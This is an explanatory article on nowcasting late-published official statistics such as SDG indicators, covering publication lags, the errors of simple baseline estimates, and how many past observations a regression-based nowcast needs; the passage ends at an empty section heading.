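# Nowcasting official statistics that are published years late

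## What a nowcast is and why some statistics arrive years late

Nowcasting means using data that come out sooner to estimate an official statistic for a period that is still running, or that has ended without an official figure. Central banks routinely nowcast gross domestic product (GDP), for which the official figure takes weeks to arrive. Many other statistics take years. In *Feasibility of nowcasting SDG indicators*, Hopp, Fu and Peltola (2022) chose world carbon dioxide emissions per unit of GDP for a trial, and found that in autumn 2021 the United Nations database of development statistics held figures for that series only from 2000 to 2018. It had none for 2019 or the first year of the pandemic.

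The target is the official statistic whose recent value is missing, here emissions per unit of GDP. The reference period is the year, quarter or month that a published figure describes. In 2021, the newest figure in the database had 2018 as its reference period. The publication lag is the time from the end of the reference period to the first release of the figure. The missing years are the reference years after the last published value, up to and including the year someone wants to estimate. For a 2021 estimate, they were 2019, 2020 and 2021. An explanatory series is a related series that comes out sooner than the target, such as monthly energy use. A nowcast uses explanatory series to estimate the target.

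The age of the latest figure can exceed the publication lag, because an annual figure keeps ageing until the next one appears. In October 2021, the latest emissions figure in the UN database was for 2018. Hopp and colleagues infer a lag of more than two and a half years, because 2018 had ended that long before. But if the 2019 figure had come out that month, its lag would have been about 21 months. If the lag was steady, the database that month puts it somewhere between 21 and 33 months, and they assume two years in their trial. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which compiles the emissions data, may also have held newer figures than the UN database showed, so anyone planning a nowcast should ask the original provider first.

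### Where the time goes

Figures for emissions per unit of GDP are late largely because statisticians must first compile data on fuel use. The United Nations' *SDG indicator metadata* (2024) describe the procedure. The IEA sends a standard questionnaire for each type of fuel to the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and to some others. The remaining countries voluntarily supply whatever energy data they have, often using their own definitions. Around thirty IEA statisticians check that each country's energy balance adds up, send queries to the country and convert its data to common definitions. They then apply standard emission factors to the fuel quantities and divide the result by GDP. The IEA publishes in April and August, with full information for two calendar years earlier and selected information for the year in between. In August 2024, for example, the data would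 be complete for 2022 and partial for 2023.

GDP is available much sooner for most large economies, so the energy component of the ratio probably causes most of the delay. Hopp and colleagues suggest that when one component delays a composite indicator, nowcasting that component alone may work better.

A world figure takes longer still. The UN computes this ratio for a region by dividing its countries' total emissions by their total GDP, so a missing return from one large country leaves a gap, and the aggregate may have to wait for the last country to report. Compilers can fill the gap with an estimate, but that also takes time. According to the United Nations' *Note to the reader* (2026), international agencies often adjust national data for comparability, and they should produce any estimates in full consultation with the national statistical authorities. The UN's industrial development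 agency, UNIDO, already nowcasts manufacturing value added, the denominator in the manufacturing version of the emissions ratio, so a published figure can itself contain a nowcast.

Poverty rates are late for a different reason. A statistical office has to interview thousands of households about what they earn or spend. It commonly spreads the interviews over many months so that harvests and holidays do not distort the results. If the survey asks about income for a whole calendar year, interviews cannot start until that year is over. Staff then check the answers, weight the sample to match the population and adjust for prices. Many poorer countries do not run such a survey every year, and faster processing cannot supply data for the years without one.

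Trade in value added measures how much of an export's value each country along the supply chain contributed. It depends on supply and use tables, which show how much of each product domestic industries and importers supplied and how much industries, households, governments and foreign buyers used. Supply has to equal use for every product, but the entries come from business surveys, customs records, tax data and household spending surveys, which rarely agree, so statisticians need a long time to reconcile them. An international body then has to combine the national tables, which includes making each country's recorded exports match its partners' recorded imports, before it can trace value across borders.

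### Nowcasts, forecasts and official figures

The word "nowcast" joins "now" to "forecast" and comes from meteorology. It was in use by December 1977, when it appeared in the title of a US government report, Scofield and Weiss (1977), *A report on the Chesapeake Bay Region Nowcasting experiment*. The Royal Meteorological Society's *Nowcasting* is therefore wrong to credit the British meteorologist Keith Browning with coining it in 1981. Browning may still have been the first to define it, as *Nowcasting Guidelines* (Schmid, Wang and Harou, 2019) says. He defined it as a detailed description of the current weather, together with a prediction of changes over the next few hours. In 2010 a working group of the World Meteorological Organization set the limit at six hours ahead.

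Economists took up the term in the 2000s. An early example is Giannone, Reichlin and Small (2005), *Nowcasting GDP and inflation*, a US Federal Reserve working paper. Bańbura, Giannone and Reichlin (2010) point out in *Nowcasting* that weather forecasters know today's weather and only have to predict tomorrow's, while economists have to forecast the present and even the recent past.

Their example, euro area GDP for the first quarter of 2010, helps distinguish a nowcast from other numbers for the same quarter. The dates from March to May below are theirs, and the later rows follow the usual order of official releases.

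| Date | Situation | A figure for the first quarter of 2010 is then a |
|---|---|---|
| December 2009 | The quarter has not begun | Forecast |
| Mid-March 2010 | The quarter is running; industrial production for January has just come out | Nowcast |
| April 2010 | The quarter is over; no official GDP figure exists | Nowcast |
| Mid-May 2010 | The first official figure appears, from incomplete data | Flash estimate |
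| Later in 2010 | Statistical offices have fuller data and expect more | Provisional figure |
| 2011 and after | Late returns and annual accounts have come in | Revision |

Flash estimates and nowcasts can both appear in the weeks after a quarter ends, so dates alone don't distinguish them. *Glossary of statistical terms associated to the estimation of key economic indicators* (Barcellan, Mazzi and colleagues, 2009) distinguishes them by method. Statisticians make a flash estimate by applying the regular figure's model to incomplete data, whereas they make a nowcast with a different model. Provisional figures and revisions are part of a statistical office's regular production. A provisional figure is an official number that the office expects to replace, and a revision is the replacement.

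In practice, the terms are used more loosely. The same glossary lists the American "advance estimate" and the British "preliminary estimate" as synonyms for a flash estimate, and the European Union and United Nations Statistics Division's *Handbook on Rapid Estimates* (2017) acknowledges that no standard terminology is widely accepted. *Nowcasting: Data delayed is data denied* (MacFeely, 2021) reports that participants at a UN workshop in February 2020 found the same inconsistency when they reviewed 18 case studies. They also did not settle who owns a nowcast of a UN indicator or what status it has. This matters in practice because a user who mistakes a nowcast for a recorded value will misjudge how much it may still change.

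Definitions of nowcasting differ on how long after a period ends an estimate still counts as a nowcast. The European Union and United Nations Statistics Division handbook places nowcasting just before or just after the end of the reference period, within a few days in its example. By that definition, an estimate of 2019 made in autumn 2021 would not be a nowcast. Hopp and colleagues include any period that is under way or has already ended, which seems the only workable definition for statistics published years late.

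### Quarterly GDP and a late annual series

Much of the literature on nowcasting concerns GDP, which is an unusually favourable case. The official figure arrives only weeks late, though that is long enough to make an early estimate useful. In 2010 the euro area lag was about six weeks. In 2013 Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, set up a task force to see whether it could cut the wait from 45 days to 30, as its *Overview of GDP flash estimation methods* (2016) describes. GDP also has a long quarterly history, and dozens of monthly series move with it. Industrial production measures part of GDP directly. Business and consumer surveys are less precise, but they typically come out shortly before the end of the month they describe.

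Bańbura and colleagues state the task formally. Let *y*ₜ be GDP growth in quarter *t*, and let Ωᵥ be the vintage of date *v*, meaning all the data available on that date. The nowcast is the expected value of growth given that vintage:

E[*y*ₜ | Ωᵥ]

The vintage has a ragged edge, because each series stops at a different month. As new figures come out, the vintage grows and the nowcaster recalculates. If one leaves aside corrections to older data, the change in the nowcast is a weighted sum of surprises:

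new nowcast − old nowcast = Σ *b*ⱼ (*x*ⱼ − E[*x*ⱼ | Ωᵥ])

Here *x*ⱼ is a newly released figure, the expectation is the model's prediction for it, and the weight *b*ⱼ reflects how much that series matters for GDP. If industrial production comes in as predicted, the nowcast doesn't change. A forecaster can repeat this update many times in a quarter, and every three months can check the last nowcast against a new official figure.

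An annual statistic with a two-year lag and about twenty values provides much less data for building and testing a model. In autumn 2021 the emissions series had 19 values, which give 18 yearly changes. A quarterly series over the same years would have had 76 values. Only one new official figure is published each year, so testing a model against ten new figures takes ten years.

The larger difference lies in the number of periods to estimate. In mid-March 2010 a nowcaster already had GDP for the last quarter of 2009 and needed one more step. With emissions per unit of GDP, call it *y*, and its yearly growth rate *g*, the value for 2021 is

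*y*₂₀₂₁ = *y*₂₀₁₈ × (1 + *g*₂₀₁₉) × (1 + *g*₂₀₂₀) × (1 + *g*₂₀₂₁)

and in autumn 2021 the database held none of the three growth rates. Suppose a model typically misses yearly growth by one percentage point. If its errors are independent from year to year, the estimated level for 2021 will typically be off by about 1.7 per cent (one per cent times the square root of three). If they all go the same way, which is likely when the model has missed a change of trend, it will be off by about 3 per cent. Someone content with a value for 2020 has two missing years to estimate and a correspondingly smaller problem.

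By October 2021, many explanatory series covered all of 2019 and 2020, so estimates for those years could draw on measurements of what had happened. The series covered only part of 2021. The monthly US energy figures that Hopp and colleagues collected, for example, have a three-month lag, so they reached only into the summer. An estimate for the whole of 2021 therefore required ordinary forecasting for the remaining months.

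Bańbura and colleagues cite a 2008 paper by Giannone, Reichlin and Small in which GDP forecasts clearly beat a naive assumption of constant growth only at very short horizons, particularly for the current quarter. The finding concerns quarterly GDP and does not apply directly to past years for which explanatory series are complete. Still, it suggests that an estimate for 2021 made in autumn 2021 deserved much less trust than one for 2019 made on the same day.

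### The SDG indicators and three criteria

Many late statistics belong to the monitoring system of the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the 17 goals, on matters from poverty to climate, that all 193 UN member states adopted in 2015. IAEG-SDGs' *Lessons from a Decade of Sustainable Development Goal Monitoring* (2026) reports that the global database grew from 330,000 data points in 2016 to more than 3 million in 2025. The UN divides the goals into 169 policy aims, which it calls "targets", a different sense of the word from the target of a nowcast. Each policy aim has one or more indicators, such as carbon dioxide emissions per unit of value added, the source of the series above.

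The IAEG-SDGs, the expert group in charge of the indicators, sorts them into tiers by how available their data are. Tier 1 indicators have a clear concept and an agreed international method, and countries regularly produce the data for at least half of the countries and half of the population in every region where the indicator is relevant. Tier 2 indicators also have a clear concept and an agreed method, but countries do not regularly produce the data. Tier 3 was for indicators without an agreed method and is now empty. The IAEG-SDGs' *Tier Classification for Global SDG Indicators* (2026) lists 165 indicators in Tier 1, 61 in Tier 2 and 8 with components in different tiers, as of 30 March 2026. Tier 1 data can still be published late, because the definition sets no limit on the publication lag.

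Hopp and colleagues considered only Tier 1 indicators for nowcasting, because a model needs past values of its target. Within that tier they judged each indicator by three criteria:

- **The publication lag** decides whether there is anything to gain. If the official figure comes out soon after the period ends, users can simply wait for it.
- **The number of past observations** limits how much a model can learn about the way the target moves with other series, and how many years are left over for testing it.
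- **Timely explanatory series** supply the evidence about the missing years themselves. Without them a statistician can only extrapolate from the target's own past, and extrapolation, as the European Union and United Nations Statistics Division handbook warns, cannot detect a turning point.

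## How long and how variable the publication lag is

The publication lag is the time between the last day of the reference period and the day the figure first came out. If a statistical office published its poverty rate for 2023 on 15 September 2025, the lag was twenty and a half months. The lag for one release is a poor guide to the lag for the next, so it is worth collecting the dates for as many past years as possible and noting both the usual lag and the range.

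Those dates are often hard to find. Hopp and colleagues looked for the lag of every Tier 1 indicator, mainly in the UN's metadata files. Some files had no information on when agencies collect or release the data, and others were incomplete or out of date. The UN database did not always match the files. It also shows only annual values, so users can't tell whether an agency has monthly or quarterly figures. For many indicators, Hopp and colleagues had to infer the lag from the most recent year of data they could find.

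That shortcut gives a range of twelve months, such as the 21 to 33 months for the emissions series. Repeated checks narrow the range. If the 2019 figure is absent on 1 October 2021 and present on 1 November, its lag is between 21 and 22 months. For earlier years, archived web pages and dated annual reports can narrow the range in the same way. A database's "last updated" date is less useful, since it may refer to a correction of old figures.

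### How old the latest figures are

In autumn 2021, Hopp and colleagues found that most Tier 1 indicators were annual and came out one to three years late. The statistical annex to the United Nations' *Progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals* (2026) suggests that not much has changed. These are the newest world figures in it for five indicators:

| World figure | Latest year | Age in mid-2026 | Origin |
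|---|---|---|---|
| Employed people in extreme poverty | 2025 | 0.5 years | Model estimates by the International Labour Organization (ILO) |
| Whole population in extreme poverty | 2024 | 1.5 years | World Bank, from household surveys |
| Carbon dioxide emissions per unit of GDP | 2023 | 2.5 years | IEA |
| Research spending as a share of GDP | 2023 | 2.5 years | UNESCO Institute for Statistics |
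| Degraded land as a share of all land | 2019 | 6.5 years | National reports of 2022, plus UN estimates |

Such a table can include a recent year even when the lag is long. The ILO made its estimates for 2025 in November 2025, before the year was over, so they are already nowcasts by the definition used here. Anyone who chose the series as a target would be predicting the output of the ILO's model.

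The UN database labels each value as country data, an estimate, or one of several categories in between, which helps to identify such cases. Development Initiatives' *Is the SDG monitoring framework broken?* (2023) used the labels to examine the figures for 2019 and found that only 44 per cent of 194 indicators came primarily from country data. However, people involved in the system told the organisation that some agencies find the categories confusing and report the wrong one.

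According to the OECD's *Mind the SDG data gaps* (2025), more than 40 per cent of SDG data points in most OECD countries were over three years old, based on the UN and OECD databases as of May 2024. Environmental and agricultural data were the oldest, while figures on employment and income inequality were more recent. In the chart behind this finding, each series is dated by the most common latest year among the countries, with the more recent year used in a tie. A series can therefore count as current even when the data for many countries are years older.

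The United Nations' *Unlocking the power of data for sustainable development*, written when the 2024 database was current, reports that about a third of indicators had no data for the past three years. The difference between this share and the OECD's 40 per cent is not evidence of a trend, because the UN counts indicators while the OECD counts data series for its own members. Neither figure distinguishes an annual series with a long lag from one published only every five years.

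Publication lags persist even though data coverage has improved. The United Nations' *Funding data and statistics* reports that almost 70 per cent of indicators had good data coverage in 2025, up from a third in 2016. But coverage doesn't measure how recent the data are. A country with figures for only 2015 and 2017 would pass even the UN's test for trend data, which requires two data points since 2015. The UN's *SDGs Report Key Messages 2026* still lists timely data among the gaps to close.

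### What each missing year costs

The simplest way to fill the missing years is to use the last published value unchanged. The error of this carry-forward estimate depends on how far the target has moved in the meantime. Suppose the yearly changes are independent, with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. After *h* missing years the error is the sum of *h* changes, which has mean *hm* and variance *hs*². The mean squared error is the square of that mean plus the variance:

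carry-forward: *h*²*m*² + *hs*²

A forecaster who knows the average change can add it once for each missing year, which removes the first term:

carry-forward plus average change: *hs*²

The target in this example falls by 1.5 per cent a year on average, with an illustrative standard deviation of 2 percentage points. World emissions per unit of GDP have fallen at roughly that pace. The United Nations annex gives 0.29 kilograms per dollar for 2000 and 0.21 for 2023, a fall of about 1.4 per cent a year. The root mean squared error (RMSE) in the table is the square root of the mean squared error, so it is in percentage points.

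| Missing years *h* | *h*²*m*² | *hs*² | RMSE, carry-forward | RMSE, average change added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 9 | 8 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 20.25 | 12 | 5.7 | 3.5 |

The first term grows with the square of *h*, so its share of the carry-forward estimate's mean squared error rises from 36 per cent after one year to 63 per cent after three. At three years, a model could easily beat the carry-forward estimate by capturing only the trend. For a target with a steady trend, the last column is therefore the fairer benchmark for a nowcast to beat.

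Both formulas are idealised. The forecaster has to estimate *m* from past changes, which adds error when the history is short, and the average may shift. Errors grow faster than in the table if changes tend to go the same way for several years running, and more slowly if they tend to reverse, as happens when sampling noise pushes a survey result up one year and it drops back the next.

Even a long lag does little harm when *m* and *s* are both small. According to the annex, forests covered 32.0 per cent of the world's land in 2020 and 31.8 per cent in 2025. Using the 2020 figure for 2025 would have produced an error of 0.2 percentage points, which for most purposes is too small to justify building a model.

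The share of land that is degraded, by contrast, rose from 11.3 per cent in 2015 to 15.5 per cent in 2019, or about one percentage point a year. If it kept rising at that rate, using the 2019 figure for 2026 would understate the share by more than seven points.

The error caused by the lag can also differ between regions for the same indicator. Carrying the 2023 rate of extreme poverty forward to 2024 would have produced an error of 0.2 percentage points for the world, but 0.9 points for Northern Africa and Western Asia, where the rate rose from 9.4 to 10.3 per cent. If 2020 had been the last known year, the error for that region would have been 2.8 points.

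### Late countries and irregular releases

Countries report the same statistic at different times, even when it is a main economic indicator. According to the foreword to the European Union and United Nations Statistics Division handbook, statisticians who met in 2009 and 2010 found large differences in how promptly countries published these indicators. A regional or world figure may have to wait until the last country reports.

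Compilers can publish without waiting for every country by setting a minimum coverage. The World Bank reports a region's poverty rate for a given year only if surveys for that year cover at least half of the region's population. For a world figure, surveys must also cover at least half of the people in low- and lower-middle-income countries. Surveys that arrive later can still change the published figures.

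It also leaves some regions without a figure. These are the latest extreme poverty rates in the annex, with the number of missing years for someone who wants an estimate for 2026:

| Area | Latest year shown | Missing years up to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| World | 2024 | 2 |
| Least developed countries | 2023 | 3 |
| Northern Africa | 2015 | 11 |
| Oceania without Australia and New Zealand | 2010 | 16 |

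The annex includes only selected years, so somewhat newer figures for the last two areas may be available elsewhere. Even so, a method that works for the world rate could be useless for Northern Africa. A series can also have gaps in the middle. Southern Asia, for example, has rates for 2020, 2023 and 2024 but none for 2015 or 2018.

Another way to avoid waiting is to combine data from different years. The annex lists the worldwide share of small industrial firms with a loan or line of credit as 32.7 per cent for "2006–2025". This figure averages the latest surveys from 177 countries, some of which could be almost twenty years old. It has no definite publication lag because it has no single reference period. A nowcaster would have to go back to each country's figure and survey date.

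When Hopp and colleagues did their survey, new data on access to basic services, anaemia in women and the management of water resources came out only every three to five years. For series like these, the interval between releases matters more than the lag. If a statistic appears every five years with a one-year lag, its latest figure is between one and six years old, and three and a half on average, whereas an annual statistic with a two-year lag is never more than three years old.

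The number of years each release covers also matters. An agency that releases data every five years may publish all five annual values, which gives a complete history, or only one, which leaves the other four years permanently blank. Sometimes releases follow no clear pattern. Hopp and colleagues found that nobody had released new data on countries' consumption of raw materials since 2017, and they could not establish the lag.

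Past lags may also be a poor guide to future ones. In February 2025 the US aid agency USAID ended its funding for the Demographic and Health Surveys, a programme of household surveys in poorer countries, and the programme stopped. The United Nations reports that 39 SDG indicators had used its data since 2015. The programme had supplied 70 per cent of the data points for contraceptive use and for experience of sexual violence. Other surveys face the same risk, since over 90 per cent of those planned in low-income countries for 2024 and 2025 relied on outside money. Lags measured before 2025 probably understate future lags for these indicators.

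### Planning for an uncertain lag

When the lag is uncertain, a forecaster may not know in advance how many years to estimate. Suppose the lag of an annual statistic has varied between 15 and 27 months, and each October a ministry wants an estimate for the current year. In October 2025, if the lag is 15 months, the 2023 figure has been out since the end of March, and only 2024 and 2025 are missing. If the lag is 27 months, the 2023 figure will not appear until the end of March 2026, so the latest value is for 2022 and three years are missing. With the numbers from the example above, the longer lag raises the RMSE of the carry-forward estimate from 4.1 to 5.7.

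A model with good explanatory series should lose less accuracy, because the additional missing year is 2023 and most series for that year are complete by October 2025. The hard part, estimating the unfinished year 2025, is the same in both cases. But the model has one fewer official value to fit, and an error in the estimate for 2023 carries over into the level for 2025.

The lag affects inputs differently when the nowcast is due a fixed time before the official release instead of on a fixed date. Suppose the ministry wants an estimate of the 2023 figure three months before its release. With the short lag, it needs the estimate in December 2024, and with the long lag, in December 2025. A related annual series with an 18-month lag comes out in mid-2025, too late for the first estimate but in time for the second. A model that depends on that series would work only in years when the official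 figure was slow.

It makes sense to prepare one version of the model for when two years of data are missing and another for when three are, and to test each with the data that would have been available at the time. Testing only on years when the statistics came out on time will overstate the model's accuracy.

### Short lags and newer figures elsewhere

The case for a nowcast depends on whether it would arrive early enough to affect a decision, so no fixed number of months makes a lag long enough to justify one. Hopp and colleagues point out that a month may be short for an economic series and long for an epidemic. If a government settles its budget in November, a September estimate could be valuable when the official figure comes out in December, but gains little when the figure comes out in October.

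For some indicators, nowcasting can save hardly any time. The share of parliamentary seats held by women changes mainly at elections, and the results are usually public within days. Hopp and colleagues found that the count of journalists killed or abducted came out without an annual lag.

In other cases, the records behind a late official series are available promptly. Once a year, the SDG database publishes the number of people who die or disappear while migrating, with a lag of about a year. The Missing Migrants Project, one of the sources for such data, publishes individual incidents as they happen. Adding up these incidents gives a provisional total without any model. Late reports may still raise the count for recent months, but that is a much smaller problem than estimating a whole year from other series.

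A forecaster should therefore first ask the original producer for newer or provisional figures. Hopp and colleagues found no newer public emissions figures in autumn 2021, but an official agency may be able to get data that the public cannot. If the IEA was already following its present schedule, its August 2021 release covered all of 2019 and part of 2020. An agency estimating 2021 would then have had two missing years instead of three, with partial data for one of them. In the example above, going from three missing years to two lowers the RMSE from 3.5 to 2.8, even after adding the average change. A model would have to reduce errors by 18 per cent to match that.

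A provisional figure is useful only if it is usually close to the final one. The forecaster can check this by comparing earlier provisional figures with the values that replaced them.

For data on a single country, the national statistical office is the place to look. Development Initiatives compared several national data portals with the UN database and found that the portals had data for years the database lacked. The Philippine portal had road death rates for 2016, 2017, 2018 and 2020, none of which were in the UN database. At least twelve data series for Uganda had similar gaps in the UN database.

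National figures are not always a direct substitute for international ones, because the international agency may have adjusted the data or used its own estimates. Malaysia's statistics department put deaths of children under five at 8.8 per 1,000 births in 2018, 7.7 in 2019 and 6.9 in 2020. The UN database had 8.4, 8.6 and 8.6 for the same years. If the UN series had stopped in 2019, adding the national figure for 2020 would have produced a drop from 8.6 to 6.9, more than twice the fall in Malaysia's own data. Comparing the two sources over the years they share would have revealed the mismatch.

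## How many past observations a nowcast needs

In their survey of development indicators, Hopp and colleagues generally treated about ten data points as the minimum for a nowcast. They did not derive the number, and they say there are no hard and fast rules for applying their criteria. Ten is a convenient rule of thumb for sorting hundreds of indicators, but whether it is enough for a particular nowcast depends on how many coefficients the forecaster estimates and how closely the target follows the explanatory series.

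### The cost of estimating coefficients

The simplest nowcasting model is a linear regression of the target on *k* explanatory series, or predictors:

*y* = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*ₖ*x*ₖ + *e*

Here *y* is the target's yearly change, and *e* is the part of it that the predictors leave unexplained, with variance *s*². A forecaster who knew *a* and all the *b*'s would have an expected squared error of *s*² for a new year. In practice the forecaster estimates them from *n* past years by least squares, which means choosing the values that make the sum of squared errors over those years as small as possible. This adds two errors. Not knowing the target's true average adds *s*²/*n*, and not knowing the coefficients adds

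*s*²(1 + 1/*n*) × *k*/(*n* − *k* − 2)

so the expected squared prediction error comes to

*s*²(1 + 1/*n*) × (*n* − 2)/(*n* − *k* − 2)

With one predictor, the second addition comes from error in the estimated slope. The slope's variance is *s*² divided by the sum of the predictor's squared deviations from its average. In a short sample this sum is sometimes small by chance, which makes the slope very uncertain. For a normally distributed predictor with variance 1, the slope's variance averages *s*²/(*n* − 3). The slope's error is multiplied by the distance between the new year's predictor and the past average, and the square of that distance averages 1 + 1/*n*.

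*Evaluation and selection of models for out-of-sample prediction* (Leeb, 2008) gives *s*²(*n* − 1)/(*n* − *k* − 1) as the corresponding formula for a model without the constant *a*, drawing on earlier work by Breiman and Freedman. Estimating the constant uses up one observation and multiplies the result by 1 + 1/*n*.

The forecaster could also ignore the predictors and use the target's average past change. The expected squared error is then the target's whole variance times 1 + 1/*n*. Let the true R² be the share of that variance that the predictors would explain if their coefficients were known. The regression beats the plain average only if (1 − R²)(*n* − 2)/(*n* − *k* − 2) is below one, which means

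R² > *k*/(*n* − 2)

| Observations *n* | Predictors *k* | True R² needed | Fitted R² needed | Relative RMSE if true R² is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.22 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.375 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.625 | 0.83 | 1.15 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.056 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 3 | 0.167 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.278 | 0.47 | 0.83 |

The last column divides the regression's RMSE by that of the plain average. Ten observations are enough for a regression with one good predictor to beat the average. But with five predictors that truly explain half the variance, the regression's RMSE is 15 per cent higher than the average's.

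The R² that statistical software reports is usually higher than the true one, because least squares also fits some of the noise. With ten observations, three useless predictors give a fitted R² of 0.33 on average. The fourth column corrects for this with a version of Tukey's Sp criterion, which estimates the squared prediction error from the errors within the sample. Leeb notes that the criterion is unbiased under the same assumptions as the formula.

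When several years are missing, every estimate is less accurate, but the threshold stays the same. Over *h* missing years, the factor 1 + 1/*n* becomes *h* + *h*²/*n* for both the regression and the plain average, so it cancels in the comparison. This holds only if the explanatory series already cover all the missing years.

### When the formula is too optimistic

The formula assumes that the observations are independent, that the relationship is linear with noise of constant variance, and that the predictors are jointly normal. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, tested the normality assumption by simulation, using 100 observations and 50 predictors. The formula for the added variance was very accurate for evenly spread predictors as well as for normal ones. When extreme values were more common than under a normal distribution, the added variance was quite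 a bit higher than the formula predicted.

The formula also assumes that the new year comes from the same distribution as the past ones. In 2020, for example, some explanatory series moved far outside their usual range. Suppose a model has one predictor and ten observations, and in the new year the predictor is five standard deviations from its past average. The expected squared error is then 3.9*s*², about three times the 1.26*s*² for a typical year. This calculation still assumes that the relationship stays linear that far from the past data.

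A more common problem is that the forecaster picks the predictors by looking at the same data. *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox* (2010) examines this with a thousand artificial datasets, each with 40 observations of a target and 20 candidate predictors, all random numbers. Choosing among useless predictors tends to produce models that seem to show a real relationship.

The risk is greater with annual statistics, because the histories are shorter and there are often more candidate predictors. Hopp and colleagues collected about 180 candidate series for their emissions trial. If 180 series were independent of one another and of the target, the best would typically have a fitted R² of about 0.6 over 11 years, or 0.4 over 18. Real economic series are highly correlated, so the figures would be somewhat lower, but a single predictor could still pass the test in the table by luck. The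 threshold *k*/(*n* − 2) is therefore a fair guide only for predictors the forecaster chose beforehand, for reasons other than their fit.

### Why no single minimum holds

Turning the threshold around gives the number of observations at which a regression starts to beat the plain average:

*n* > 2 + *k*/R²

A nowcast using one predictor with a true R² of 0.5 needs five past observations to break even, while one using five predictors with a joint R² of 0.2 needs 28. A worthwhile improvement takes more observations.

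In the literature on short series, Hyndman and Kostenko (2007) also find no simple rules about sample size and consider the published tables oversimplified. Their paper, *Minimum Sample Size requirements for Seasonal Forecasting Models*, does give the minimum number of observations needed to fit some models. For one common seasonal method, *Know your time series* gives this minimum as nine quarterly or 17 monthly observations. Noisy series need far more.

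Other rules of thumb give different answers. R-bloggers' *time horizon in forecasting and rules of thumb* (2011) discusses a rule that the history should be twice as long as the period to be forecast, so six observations would be enough to estimate three missing years. Some textbooks recommend having 30 observations before fitting an ARIMA model, a common model that predicts a series from its own past. *Fitting models to short time series*, a post on Rob Hyndman's blog Hyndsight, finds no justification for that number.

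Hyndman also ran an automatic ARIMA procedure, which weighs a model's fit against its number of coefficients, on the 144 series with fewer than 20 observations in an early forecasting competition. The selected models had at most one coefficient for 127 of the series, and never more than three. They used no explanatory series, so the result does not directly limit how many coefficients a nowcast can have, but it suggests that most short series can support only very simple models.

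More flexible methods probably need even longer histories. *Machine Learning vs Statistical Methods for Time Series Forecasting* (2019) examines why machine learning did worse than simpler statistical methods in an earlier comparison of 1,045 monthly series. Its working hypothesis is that the series, which averaged 118 observations, were too short. If so, a machine learning method is unlikely to learn much from 20 annual values alone.

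### What shortens a history

The number of values in a database usually overstates how many observations a model can use. The emissions trial by Hopp and colleagues had 19 annual values, but the first version of the model learned from only 11 observations:

| Step | Observations left | True R² needed for three predictors |
|---|---|---|
| Published values, 2000–2018 | 19 | – |
| Convert to yearly growth rates | 18 | 0.19 |
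| Hold back 2015–2018 for the final test | 14 | 0.25 |
| Hold back 2012–2014 for choosing a model | 11 | 0.33 |

Their final model had nine explanatory series. With nine annual predictors and 11 observations, *n* − *k* − 2 is zero, so the expected squared error of least squares is infinite. The formula doesn't apply to the neural network they used, but they still had only 11 values of the target to train it on at that stage.

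Converting to growth rates costs one observation and is usually worth it, because the levels of a trending series are far from independent. The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would provide as much information. For the slope on one predictor, a rough approximation is

*n* × (1 − *ρ*ₓ*ρ*ₑ)/(1 + *ρ*ₓ*ρ*ₑ)

where *ρ*ₓ is the predictor's correlation with its own value a year earlier and *ρ*ₑ is the same for the unexplained part of the target. Suppose both are 0.9 for levels and 0.3 for growth rates. Twenty levels are then worth about two independent observations, while the 19 growth rates calculated from them are worth about 16.

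Holding years back for testing leaves fewer for estimating the model, but the forecaster can re-estimate it on all the years before producing the real nowcast. *Forecasting very short time series*, a textbook version of Hyndman's post, suggests using the AICc when there are too few years to hold any back. The AICc combines a model's fit with a penalty for each coefficient to approximate its error on new data.

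Leeb's analysis suggests some caution with such scores when a model has many predictors for its sample size. With five predictors, ten observations and no constant, the older AIC, on Leeb's scale, is on average about 40 per cent below the true expected squared error, which makes the model look better than it is. The AICc is about twelve times too high, so it would almost always reject such a model, which is the safer mistake with so few years. The Sp criterion has neither bias under the formula's assumptions but, like the other two, it cannot correct for a search through 180 candidates.

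A single missing year in the middle of a series removes two growth rates, the one into that year and the one out of it. A survey that ran every second year for twenty years provides ten values but no yearly changes, so the forecaster has to model two-year changes instead.

A change of definition has a similar effect. If it only shifts the level of the series, the forecaster can drop the one growth rate that compares the old definition with the new. But if a poverty survey switches from measuring income to measuring spending, the new series may respond differently to wages and prices, and the earlier years may then be of little use.

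Interpolated values can make a history look much longer than it is. Suppose an agency has surveys for 2000, 2005, 2010, 2015 and 2020 and fills in the years between them with straight lines. The database then has 21 values and 20 yearly changes, but only four of those changes are distinct, and each appears five times. A model with three predictors would appear to need a true R² of only 0.17 to be useful. With only the four real five-year changes, a least-squares regression on the same predictors fits the past perfectly and is useless for prediction.

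Interpolation also distorts tests. The filled-in value for 2018 depends on the 2020 survey, so it contains information that nobody had in 2018. A model can score well on such values just by continuing a straight line. The forecaster should remove interpolated values before counting observations, using the labels in the UN database or the agency's own notes.

Short explanatory series can also limit a nowcast, since a model can only be estimated on periods that have data for both the target and the predictors. In *A Quality Assessment Framework for Maintaining & Publishing New Indicators*, Kapetanios and Papailias (2022) nowcast monthly GDP using new British data on card spending, job advertisements and traffic. Most of these series began around mid-2019, which left only about 30 monthly observations, a sample they call very short. Adding the new data still reduced the error slightly in four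 out of five types of model. An annual target would have had two or three observations over the same period.

### Why monthly inputs do not add observations

Eighteen years of monthly industrial production data contain 216 values. But if the target is annual, the model has only 18 outcomes from which to estimate how the target responds to production.

Using the 12 months as 12 separate predictors raises the required true R² to 12/16, or 0.75. Averaging them into one annual predictor lowers it to 1/16, or about 0.06. Copying each annual figure of the target and the predictor into 12 monthly rows leaves the estimated slope unchanged, but software that treats the 216 rows as independent will report a standard error about 3.5 times too small.

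Monthly data show what has happened so far in an unfinished year and provide many observations of how the explanatory series move together. A forecaster can use those observations to combine dozens of series into one or two common factors, so the annual regression has one or two coefficients to estimate instead of dozens.

More frequent values of the target itself do add observations. For example, when Hopp and colleagues did their survey, the cost of sending remittances had a little over four years of quarterly data, or at least 16 values. These are worth fewer than 16 independent observations if neighbouring quarters are similar.

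### Fewer and smaller coefficients

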